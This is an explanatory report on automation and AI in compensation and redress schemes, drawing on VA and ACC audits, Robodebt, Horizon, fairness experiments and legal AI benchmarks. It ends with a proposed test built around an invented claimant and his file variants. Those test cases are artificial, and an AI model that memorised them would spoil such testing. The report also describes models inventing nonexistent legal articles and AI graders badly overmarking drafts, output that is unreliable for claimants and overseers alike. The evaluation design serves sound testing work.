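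In 2018 ACC introduced a statistical model to approve simple claims when people first reported an injury. ACC was already accepting over 96 per cent of about two million claims a year, and about 90 per cent needed no further information. The new system passed complicated claims to staff and would never decline a claim automatically, according to Canlas in *New ACC system to speed up claims approval*, so a mistake by the model could delay a claim but not decline it.

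Health Accelerator (2026), a group backed by New Zealand general practice networks, built a tool to search clinics' records for consultations that ACC should have paid for but the clinics had never billed. The group reports that the tool has recovered more than NZ$500,000, which went to clinics, not patients. This shows that an automated search can find money ACC owes as well as money it might save.

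A redress scheme could run both searches, using one tool to look for signs of fraud and another to find people who claimed for a beating but whose files also record an injury that the tariff covers. The woman from the children's home might not know that she could claim for her lost schooling. Even if her file mentions it, a scheme that searches only for reasons to doubt her may never tell her.

### Automatic approvals for bereaved families

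The VA has gone further than ACC did in 2018 by letting software approve some claims from start to finish. When a veteran dies because of military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents can receive a monthly payment. Since May 2020 the department has phased in a system that scans documents such as the death certificate, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets them, the system grants it, authorises the payment and produces the letter. Every claim it cannot grant goes to an employee, so the system cannot refuse anyone.

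VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of these approvals from September 2023 to August 2024 and estimated the results for the whole year, which had about 8,119:

| Problem | Found in sample of 160 | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| No full written explanation | 159 | 8,107 |
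| Letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The audit covered in WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) found a legal or procedural fault in nearly every decision, but it also found that the evidence supported most of the approvals, so the headline gives the wrong impression. About 5 per cent of the decisions led to a wrong payment. That estimate comes from only nine cases, so the true number of such decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 124 to 713, and the auditors cautiously reported "at least 2 percent".

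The audit did not test a matching sample of decisions by staff, so it cannot show that the software was worse. Staff reportedly often gave short explanations too. The department dropped the requirement for longer ones in March 2025, after the auditors raised the issue.

Some of the faults can still affect the families. A finding in the claimant's favour, such as a finding that military service caused the death, normally binds the officials who handle any later claim. If a widow's letter omits that finding, she may not know that she no longer has to prove the cause of death. The department maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law, although staff in the office responsible had agreed with the auditors' findings.

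The software repeated the same omission in thousands of letters. In April 2020, a month before the rollout began, an analyst reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The department closed the report that month without fixing the problem. Its quality reviewers later used a checklist that covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, but not whether the letter contained everything the law requires. The department argued that checklists for manual claims exist to catch variation between employees, which software does not have. That is a reason to use a different checklist, but catching an error matters even more when software repeats it every time.

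A system that can only approve claims can also underpay them. In some cases, this one granted the basic payment but left out an extra amount for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver. A separate VA calculator for severely disabled veterans had a similar fault. The inspector general investigated it after receiving an allegation in November 2023 that it gave wrong results for several combinations of disabilities (VA OIG, 2025). Dayton Daily News' *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* reports that the errors lowered payments for certain complex conditions. The auditors confirmed the errors with test scenarios, not actual claims, so the number of veterans affected is unclear. Underpaid claimants may never complain, because they receive a letter saying their claim was approved.

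The department credits automation with faster and better decisions. According to MeriTalk, the department says that the average disability claim now takes 80.7 days, down from 141.5, and that accuracy has reached 94 per cent. Automation may not explain all of the time saved, because the department has also changed other things. In the blood pressure project, it could not separate the effect of automation from that of giving some claims priority. The accuracy figure is less convincing because the department's reviewers once gave a perfect score to faulty summary sheets.

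The VA now plans to use generative AI, which produces text, for more of the work. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, lists document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" among the planned uses. Thomas warned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their output, which could make errors harder to detect and appeals more complicated. The inspector general could trace the missing evidence in the survivors' letters to a fixed rule, but a language model that left out a different document each time would be much harder to audit.

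According to U.S. Medicine, a VA official assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That assurance does not cover the survivors' claims that software approves on its own. If a model makes the preliminary decision on a disability claim, the employee will start from a suggested answer, as ACC's advisers do, and the department will need to measure how often employees correct wrong suggestions.

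## Whether claimants trust a decision made with AI

A promise that a trained employee decides every claim, like the one the VA official gave Congress, only reassures claimants who trust the employee's office. Claimants in redress schemes have less reason for that trust, because the body that pays often did the harm or has close ties to whoever did, whereas an insurer assessing a car accident claim did not cause the crash. The Home Office runs the Windrush scheme, and the Post Office initially ran the largest scheme for the postmasters it had pursued. If the church that ran the children's home offers the woman a low figure, she has good reason to wonder whether it is protecting its own money.

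The Infected Blood Compensation Authority is legally separate from the government, which funds it. Urch and Hobbs thought it mattered "hugely" that the authority had an independent-minded board and could decide each case without interference. They also found that the board and the Cabinet Office, the department that oversees the authority, had different ideas of what independence meant.

Urch and Hobbs summarise the authority's baseline research on trust, from early 2025, as "a third trust us, a third don't, a third don't know". The research measured trust in the authority as a whole, not in its use of AI. The answers may also have changed, because most of the payments so far were made after the research. In October 2025, Urch and Hobbs still could not confirm that the infected blood community trusted the authority to pay compensation competently and fairly, and they suspected that this was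 its weakest objective.

### When officials believed the computer

Some claimants have a more specific reason to distrust AI, because officials have already harmed them by relying on a computer. Three of the best-known cases involved quite different systems, and none of them was a language model.

Horizon, the accounting software behind the Post Office prosecutions, reported shortfalls that did not exist. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and postmasters had little access to the data that could have provided that evidence. A scheme that uses AI on their claims should therefore let them see and dispute the records behind any figure. It should also be careful about which records it gives the model, because a model that calculated a postmaster's losses from Horizon data could repeat the original errors.

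Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to calculate welfare debts. It averaged a person's annual income from tax records across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would find A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. The agency then expected the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

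The software's arithmetic was correct, so testing it would not have found the problem. The government had adopted a false assumption and made claimants prove it wrong. A redress office would make a similar mistake if it treated a failed search of the registers as proof that someone never lived in a home.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay years of benefits. It used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials examined high-scoring applications without knowing what had raised the score. The model was only one cause, because parents could also lose their whole benefit over small errors under the law, and officials ran their own searches for fraud. But these parents would have little reason to be reassured that a person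 makes the final decision, since officials decided their cases too.

Amsterdam later tested Smart Check, a separate tool that scored welfare applications for risk. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the tool disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason. The city suspended it in 2025.

### What makes a procedure feel fair

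Psychologists use the term procedural justice for the fairness of how a decision is made, as opposed to its result. For the woman from the children's home, it has four main parts. She can give her account to someone who considers it (voice). The assessor has no stake in the outcome and treats similar claims alike (neutrality). Officials treat her as a person whose view matters (respect), and they explain the result (reasons).

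*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews several decades of research on procedural fairness. People who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them. They think a procedure is fairer when they can speak and feel that someone has listened, even if what they say has little influence on the outcome. People who lose want reasons more than people who win do, and they accept specific explanations more readily than vague ones. These findings matter for schemes like Windrush, where many claimants are awarded nothing.

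The two main explanations for these findings are that people may value a hearing or an appeal because it can correct mistakes, or because it shows that the institution respects them. If claimants only wanted fewer mistakes, a sufficiently accurate AI system could decide claims without hearings or appeals.

### Human and AI judges compared

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a language model. In the first, 1,710 Americans read about a man who wanted a refund for a damaged camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The man always lost, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether someone else could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

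Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a scale from 1 to 7 when an algorithm rather than a human decided. A second experiment with 5,086 people, which used only the bail case, found a gap of 0.58. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points on average and understandable reasoning by 0.30, with no clear difference between human and algorithmic judges. Together, these gains are about as large as the gap, so an algorithmic decision with both could seem about as fair as a human decision with neither, but a human decision with both would still seem fairer.

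Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness each explained more than a quarter of the gap in the second experiment. The belief that John had a voice explained only 2 per cent. This analysis depends on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If it is right, people might accept AI judges more readily once they had evidence that the judges were accurate. Such evidence is hard to get for redress claims because nobody has an authoritative set of right answers.

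In a follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a third kind of judge, a human who sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. They tested all three kinds in two experiments with 7,651 people. Adding the human closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely examined the case. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), participants also rated AI judges as less fair but saw little difference between human judges who worked alone and those who worked with AI.

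The human reviewer reassured some groups more than others. In the study by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, the fairness gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. HKU's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of the research, reports that Black participants rated the combined procedure as less fair than White participants did. Many Windrush claimants are Black and have already had bad experiences with officials, so they may be harder to reassure than the average participant in these experiments.

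### People who depend on the decision

Participants in the court experiments judged what happened to someone else. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people who receive benefits about decisions like those they face. Three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain tested how many extra wrong refusals participants would accept for a faster answer.

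In the two studies that compared AI with public servants, participants rated each choice from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The British study concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the British average was 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant. On average, British participants accepted about five percentage points more wrong refusals for each week saved, compared with 2.4 points in the American study.

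Claimants were modestly less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British study paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

Officials who design a redress scheme are rarely claimants themselves, so they may make the same mistake. The infected blood authority has an advisory panel of people affected by the scandal, which is a better guide to what claimants will accept than a survey of the general public.

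In the third study, benefit claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants when choosing between two AI systems. This may not hold for redress, because someone who expects to die within a year may accept risks that a benefit claimant would not.

### When people prefer the algorithm

People in some experiments preferred AI decision-makers. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute money among them. Concern about human bias did not explain the preference. But participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on how much they received and what they considered fair. A claimant might similarly ask for an algorithm and then dislike its decision.

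*External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 people. Those who attributed inequality to external causes rather than to individuals were more likely to want an algorithm to make decisions in areas including healthcare and recruitment. Someone who blames a biased system for their disadvantage may prefer software to an official from that system.

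This could apply to a Windrush claimant who thinks a caseworker has treated siblings unequally. But the claimant may not see software that the Home Office buys and configures as any more neutral than its staff. An AI system run by a body with no financial interest in the outcome might be more acceptable, but these experiments did not test that.

### Four safeguards

Schemes can tell claimants that they used AI, give written reasons, offer a human decision and provide an independent appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured separately how much people value several of these. In their experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems whose features varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

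| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first, then a human decides | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
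| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

These figures come from hypothetical choices. Unlike a job seeker, who can apply elsewhere, a survivor usually has only one scheme to apply to. The experiment also left out the drawbacks of using each safeguard, such as a longer wait for a human.

A notice that AI "may" have played a part can mislead people as well as inform them. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) tested a language model that only gave information about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Participants confused it with a system that decides claims and worried about AI making decisions. The woman cannot learn what happened to her own claim from a general statement on a website, like the Australian department's. It would help more to explain in her letter that software had searched two registers for her name and that a named official had read the results and decided.

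Disclosing the use of AI may lower trust, as it did for supportive messages in Rubin and colleagues' experiments. Disclosure is still useful, because a claimant who doesn't know that software searched the registers has no reason to ask whether it missed her.

**Written reasons.** Participants in the robot court experiments valued reasoning that someone else could follow. The researchers described it as a flowchart that would let John see how much each factor mattered and how different facts would change the result. A letter that multiplies fourteen months by a published rate meets that description, but a language model's fluent explanation of why a beating was "serious" rather than "severe" may not, because the explanation may not match the process that produced the label. Claimants might find such an explanation satisfying but be unable to use it to find a mistake. Outsiders have a similar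 problem in New Zealand because ACC blacked out its tool's instructions.

Job seekers valued human involvement about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points. They had only a three-point preference for a human who decided after seeing AI suggestions over one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. That difference matters much more for redress than one would guess from the three-point gap, because if a model screens claims and an official reads only those that pass, no person sees the claims it wrongly rejects.

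An option to ask for a human decision is of little use if the wait is much longer. A dying claimant, for example, has no real choice if a human decision would take another year.

**Independent appeal.** Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued human review after a rejection, but Dong and colleagues found that an appeal route did not significantly change British participants' preferences between AI and public servants. These results are compatible because the job seekers were choosing between hiring systems that all used AI, so human review made some more attractive than others, whereas the British participants could choose a public servant instead, and the appeal route was not enough to make them choose the AI.

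Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued the review about equally whether the system made many mistakes or few. This is hard to explain if they wanted the review only to correct errors. They may have valued it as a sign of respect, or doubted that a review would work in a system that made many mistakes.

A review can correct an error in a redress claim only if the reviewer looks at new or original evidence. A reviewer who relies on the same failed search will probably refuse the woman's claim again.

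### Rights in the EU and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, as well as rights to human intervention and to contest the result. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of how an automated decision was made and what it produced, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

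The EU's AI Act will add duties such as human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) and postponed the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Those uses include public authorities assessing eligibility for essential benefits. It is unclear whether redress counts as such a benefit, because it responds to a wrong rather than to need.

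Until 5 February 2026, British law prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new rules generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and do not apply to earlier decisions. The data protection regulator, the ICO, calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

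Stricter rules still apply to sensitive information, including health data. Most infected blood claims and many abuse claims rely on such data, so those schemes have less freedom to automate decisions than an employer sorting job applications.

Most of these protections apply only when no human makes the decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If a search tool misses a claimant's register entry, the rules usually won't cover the claimant, because an official will have considered the rest of the file and refused the claim.

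The meaning of "meaningful" therefore matters, and ministers can make regulations about which cases meet the test. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) contains this power for law enforcement, and the general rules contain a matching one. So in a state-run redress scheme, the government could help define when its own officials have examined a claim closely enough. The law also gives little detail on who should hear appeals against a scheme's decisions, so each scheme's own rules have to make those appeals independent.

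### Acceptance without accuracy

Trust is an attitude claimants have towards a scheme, while trustworthiness depends on how the scheme behaves, including whether its decisions are accurate and whether it is honest about its mistakes. Officials who relied on Horizon trusted a system that did not deserve it. The infected blood authority could deserve more trust than it receives, since people whom the state has harmed may reasonably wait for evidence before trusting it.

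Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a brief human check could make people accept a flawed algorithm. A popular safeguard, such as an appeal, could do the same for a flawed compensation scheme. Suppose one office wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 genuine claimants, and 40 of them win on appeal, leaving 160 unpaid. An office that offers no appeal but wrongly refuses only 150 of 1,000 would leave fewer genuine claimants unpaid.

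If claimants had the same preferences as the job seekers, the first office would be more popular. Offering an appeal would raise its chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points, while the second office's lower error rate would raise that office's chance by only about seven. Yet the first office leaves ten more genuine claimants without money. It would leave fewer of them without money than the second only if more than 50 of the 200 people it wrongly refused appealed and won.

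Distrust can also do harm, because someone who expects a computer to accuse them of fraud may never claim, and would then not appear in any count of wrong refusals. A scheme therefore has good reason to seek trust, but should do so by publishing information that claimants and their advisers can check, such as how often appeals change a decision and how often the search tool misses an entry.

Job seekers in the experiment valued an independent bias audit less than any other safeguard, perhaps because it gives an individual nothing to use. But an audit can find errors that individual claimants cannot. The bereaved American families had no way of knowing that software had left the same findings out of thousands of letters until an inspector general with access to the files revealed it.

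## How to test a model on redress cases

An office can find many of a model's faults by giving it practice claims and marking the results before using it on real claims.

No single accuracy score is enough to judge a model on redress cases. Past awards may be unjust, and several amounts may be defensible for one claim. In Pu and colleagues' Strasbourg test, awarding nothing to anyone gave a lower average error than GPT-5.4's awards did. A score for the amount also doesn't measure whether the model had good reasons for it.

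### Benchmarks that mark the reasoning

Since 2025, several research groups have published tests that grade a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious of these on moral questions. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that badly damages an answer, to +3, for something essential. An AI grader decides which criteria the model's reasoning meets.

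A redress test must not reward one conclusion over another, so a well-argued award of £25,000 should score as highly as an equally well-argued award of £30,000. Chiu and colleagues checked their test for this by having experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of its dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance.

GPT-5 met 85 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 52 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 80 and 27 per cent respectively. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, its reasoning left out the risk that students who relied on the tutors might think less for themselves and then play worse in tournaments. Both models now have successors. The comparison between them is also rough, because Chiu and colleagues marked the reasoning that models produce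 before they answer, and some companies release only a summary of it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores are due more to the criteria than to the models. They asked models to write a list of criteria for each dilemma, as the philosophers had. GPT-5.4's lists covered 88 per cent of what was in the human lists, although its ordinary answers had scored only 68 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that each criterion must describe something most good answers would include. After two AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

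The rewriting probably removed some unfair demands, but it also made the test easier for every model. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89 on the new version. If a small model scores almost as well as the best ones, the test can't help an office choose between them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not check whether a model's recommendation follows from its argument. The wording of the criteria can move a score by 18 points, so the office should try its criteria on letters written by experienced staff before using them to mark a model.

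Recent legal benchmarks also grade more than the conclusion. *PLawBench* (2026) gives separate marks for the conclusion, the reading of the facts, the reasoning steps and the choice of statute, so a model can earn marks for sound steps even when its conclusion is wrong. *PRBench* (2025) includes criteria on whether an answer respects deadlines and whether another professional could check the work.

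*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned court judgments into about 24,000 trees of arguments and conclusions, and measured how many of the issues a model covered and how many it got right. Training a model on these criteria made it correct more often, but it covered fewer issues. A model trained this way to assess compensation claims might value a broken bone accurately but omit the claimant's lost schooling.

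None of these benchmarks covers redress. The Strasbourg test is the closest in subject, but it scores only the amount. An office would have to write its own cases.

### One claim in five versions

The case below is invented. Thomas Reed is 79 and says that he lived in a church-run children's home from the age of eight to the age of ten. His file contains:

- his statement that the superintendent beat him with a strap about once a week, and broke his wrist in the winter of 1956;
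- the home's admissions register, which lists "T. Reed, aged 8" in March 1955;
- a note that a flood destroyed the discharge register;
- a hospital record from November 1956 of a broken wrist, which gives the cause as "fall";
- a school roll that places him at his aunt's address in September 1957;
- statements from two other former residents, who describe the same superintendent using a strap but do not mention Reed;
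- a specialist's letter, which says that he has lung cancer and probably about six months to live.

The scheme decides claims on the balance of probabilities. It ignores criminal convictions and deducts any earlier compensation for the same abuse. It takes claims in the order they arrive, except that people with less than a year to live go first. Its published tariff has four levels:

| Level | Physical abuse | Award |
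|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolated incidents | £5,000 to £10,000 |
| 2 | Repeated, without serious injury | £10,000 to £20,000 |
| 3 | Repeated, with a serious injury that healed | £20,000 to £40,000 |
| 4 | Repeated, with a lasting disability | £40,000 to £70,000 |

A panel of adjudicators and survivors values the claim before anyone runs the model. Members first work alone, then agree on the lowest and highest amounts they could all defend. Suppose they place Reed at level 3 and settle on £24,000 to £32,000. They also write down the points that good reasoning would include. One is that the hospital record confirms the injury and its date but not its cause, because whoever brought the boy in probably supplied the word "fall". Another is that the missing discharge register should not count against him, since he had no control over it.

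The office then makes four more versions of the file, each with one change:

| Version | What changes | Amount the panel expects | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | £24,000 to £32,000 | Priority |
| Conviction | He went to prison for robbery in 1971 | £24,000 to £32,000 | Priority |
| Severity | The wrist healed badly and he lost the use of his hand | £45,000 to £60,000 | Priority |
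| Life expectancy | He has no cancer and is in good health | £24,000 to £32,000 | Ordinary |
| Earlier payment | A court has already awarded him £45,000 for this abuse, and the church has paid it | Nil | Priority |

The model should see each version in a fresh conversation, so that it can't compare them. Posner and Saran cite a warning by Gui and Toubia that a model may fill in other details to match the one that changed. For instance, if the healthy Reed's file doesn't describe his earlier life, a model might assume that the abuse had harmed him less. The office can reduce this risk by stating the effects of the abuse in every version.

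The cases should also stay private, since a model trained on them may simply repeat the expected answers. Chiu and colleagues hold back half of their dilemmas for this reason.

### Scoring the amount

An offer inside the panel's range has an error of zero. For any other offer, the error is the distance to the nearest edge of the range, divided by the width of the range. These are the results of an invented model:

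| Version | Offer | Distance from range | Width of range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £26,000 | £0 | £8,000 | 0 |
| Conviction | £20,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 | 0.5 |
| Severity | £36,000 | £9,000 | £15,000 | 0.6 |
| Life expectancy | £30,000 | £0 | £8,000 | 0 |

The model's average error is 0.275. A model that ignored the file and always offered £28,000 would have an average error of 0.283, because its offer would be inside the range in three versions and £17,000 below it in the severity version. These averages are almost the same, but the models have very different faults. The first took £6,000 off its offer when the file included a robbery that should have been ignored under the rules, while the second would not raise its offer for a lost hand.

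So the office should also compare offers between versions, which catches a problem that checking each offer against its range misses. The model offered the healthy man £4,000 more than the dying one and scored zero both times. A gap that small might be chance, and the office would have to run each version perhaps 20 times to find out.

Dividing by the width of the range makes the test stricter when the panel was more certain. A miss of £4,000 counts as 0.5 when the range is £8,000 wide, but only about 0.27 when it is £15,000 wide. But a panel can make any model look good by agreeing on very wide ranges, which is one reason to fix the ranges in advance. The formula also treats underpayment and overpayment alike. Both of the invented model's errors are underpayments, and a scheme that has promised generosity should report underpayments separately.

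### Order, nil awards and stated uncertainty

The severity version should receive more than each of the other three paid versions, which gives three pairs to check. The invented model gets all three right, even though its offer for the lost hand is much too low. The model that always offers £28,000 gets none right. The queue needs a separate check that the healthy Reed comes after the dying one in every pair.

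The amount formula can't score the earlier-payment version, because a range from zero to zero has no width. The office can instead count how often the model awards nothing when nothing is due and how often it awards nothing when something is due. It needs both counts, since a model that refused everyone would get every nil case right. The model's reasons also matter a lot. Reed should get no money because the court's payment is more than the scheme would give him, but a model that awarded nothing because it disbelieved him would have made a serious mistake.

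A model should also say how sure it is. The office could ask for the probability that Reed was still living in the home in November 1956, when his wrist broke. Nobody can score that answer from an invented file alone, so the office could take closed claims with complete registers, hide some pages, and ask the model how likely it thinks certain facts are that the hidden pages settle.

The usual penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. An answer of 80 per cent is penalised 0.04 if the fact is true and 0.64 if it is false, while an answer of 50 per cent is always penalised 0.25. Over many claims, about 80 per cent of the facts that the model rates at 80 per cent should be true. Hiding pages at random makes the test easier than real cases, where a flood or a careless clerk may have removed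 all the records about the same few children.

### Marking the letter

The model also drafts the decision letter, and the panel marks it against a list like this one:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names the beatings and the broken wrist | 3 |
| States that the church accepts responsibility, in words the church has approved | 3 |
| Does not describe the injury as a fall | 3 |
| Recognises something Reed said about the effect on him | 2 |
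| Explains how the scheme reached the amount | 2 |

A letter that meets every criterion except the fourth scores 11 out of 13, or 85 per cent. A letter that meets every criterion except the third scores 10, or 77 per cent, even though it repeats to a dying man the false story that hid his abuse. The office should therefore fail a letter for certain faults, including this one and inventing a document or legal authority, whatever its total score.

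Survivors and adjudicators should mark the letters separately, and the office should publish both sets of marks. Adjudicators are better placed to check a letter against the file and the rules, while survivors are better placed to judge whether it acknowledges what happened. If adjudicators give a letter 12 and survivors give it 6, the average of 9 reflects neither group's view.

The office should mix staff letters in with the model's and hide who wrote each one, because people give the same words lower marks when they believe AI wrote them. The staff letters also show what the scheme achieves now. In the earlier-payment version, the office should look especially closely at the letter's marks, because the letter is all Reed will receive.

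### AI graders

Marking hundreds of letters by hand is slow and expensive, and survivors may find it distressing. But a model can be a very poor substitute for human markers, as *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate reads the facts of a case and drafts a judgment. The official examiners marked the models' drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

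| Model | Examiners' mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a smaller Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The examiners failed all three drafts against a pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o passed them all easily. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave every draft 0 out of 30, and GPT-4o gave every draft 28. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the draft that the examiners thought was hopeless from the two they thought were bad.

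The drafts were fluent enough to look like valid judgments at first, even to the examiners. The examiners found the faults, including articles of law that do not exist, only when they read closely. A human marker in a hurry could make the same mistake as GPT-4o.

The study covers one exam case and three drafts, and all the models in it are now old. Other research is more favourable to AI graders, at least for simpler tasks. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains personal information. GPT-4o and several larger open models agreed closely with the human labels, though these all came from one person. Karp and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4.1 was about 98 per cent accurate at extracting dates, fees and similar details from 101 cases.

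*LEXam* (2025) found that AI graders' marks on law exam answers generally followed human marks. GPT-4o was the most lenient of the four AI graders, and the gaps between AI and human marks were largest where the human markers disagreed among themselves. *LEXam* recommends using several AI graders and taking the lowest mark. In *MoReBench*, the best grader was GPT-5, which scored 77 on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the human labels.

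Running the same grader again does little to catch grading errors. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), AI graders gave the same verdict more than 99 per cent of the time, but the evidence they cited often changed between runs.

An office could reasonably let a model check whether a letter gives the right dates and mentions the broken wrist. People should judge whether the letter accepts responsibility and whether its reasons support the award, until the office has evidence that the model can do this too. It can get that evidence by having people and the model grade the same letters, including some that are fluent but contain serious mistakes.

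### Whether the same claim gets the same answer

Reed's result should not depend on which day someone runs the model. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions, 20 times each in identical words, using settings meant to make the answers as predictable as possible. They based the questions on US appeals in which one judge had dissented, so the cases were hard. Each question had two possible answers, one for each side.

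Claude 3.5 gave answers for both sides on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The reasoning model o1 did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently each time. That may be forgivable on a close question, but two claimants with the same history could get different results by chance.

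Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If a model puts Reed at level 3 in 14 of 20 runs and at level 2 in the other six, its stability is 70 per cent.

All four of those models are old, and some newer ones repeat their answers much more reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the expected law in every run of Posner and Saran's car accident experiment. Outside law, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict the same people's survey answers ten times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. None of these experiments used Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, so it is unclear how stable the newer models would be on them.

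A model can give the same wrong answer every time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 per cent of the questions, and when they got a question wrong, they usually repeated the same wrong answer. Taking the majority answer would not have corrected most of these errors. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 applied a rule with exceptions nested three deep, and in every run it found the same eligible person ineligible. Redress rules often have nested exceptions too. For example, a scheme may refuse late claims unless the claimant was ill, but still refuse them if the illness ended months before the claim arrived.

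*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) therefore separates answers that are right in every run from those that are merely the same in every run. On the contracts part of that test, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 84 per cent of the time, but it answered only 21 of the 30 items correctly in all twelve responses. For Reed's claim, the office should count how many of the 20 runs fall inside the panel's range and report the lowest offer, because a real claimant will receive only one offer.

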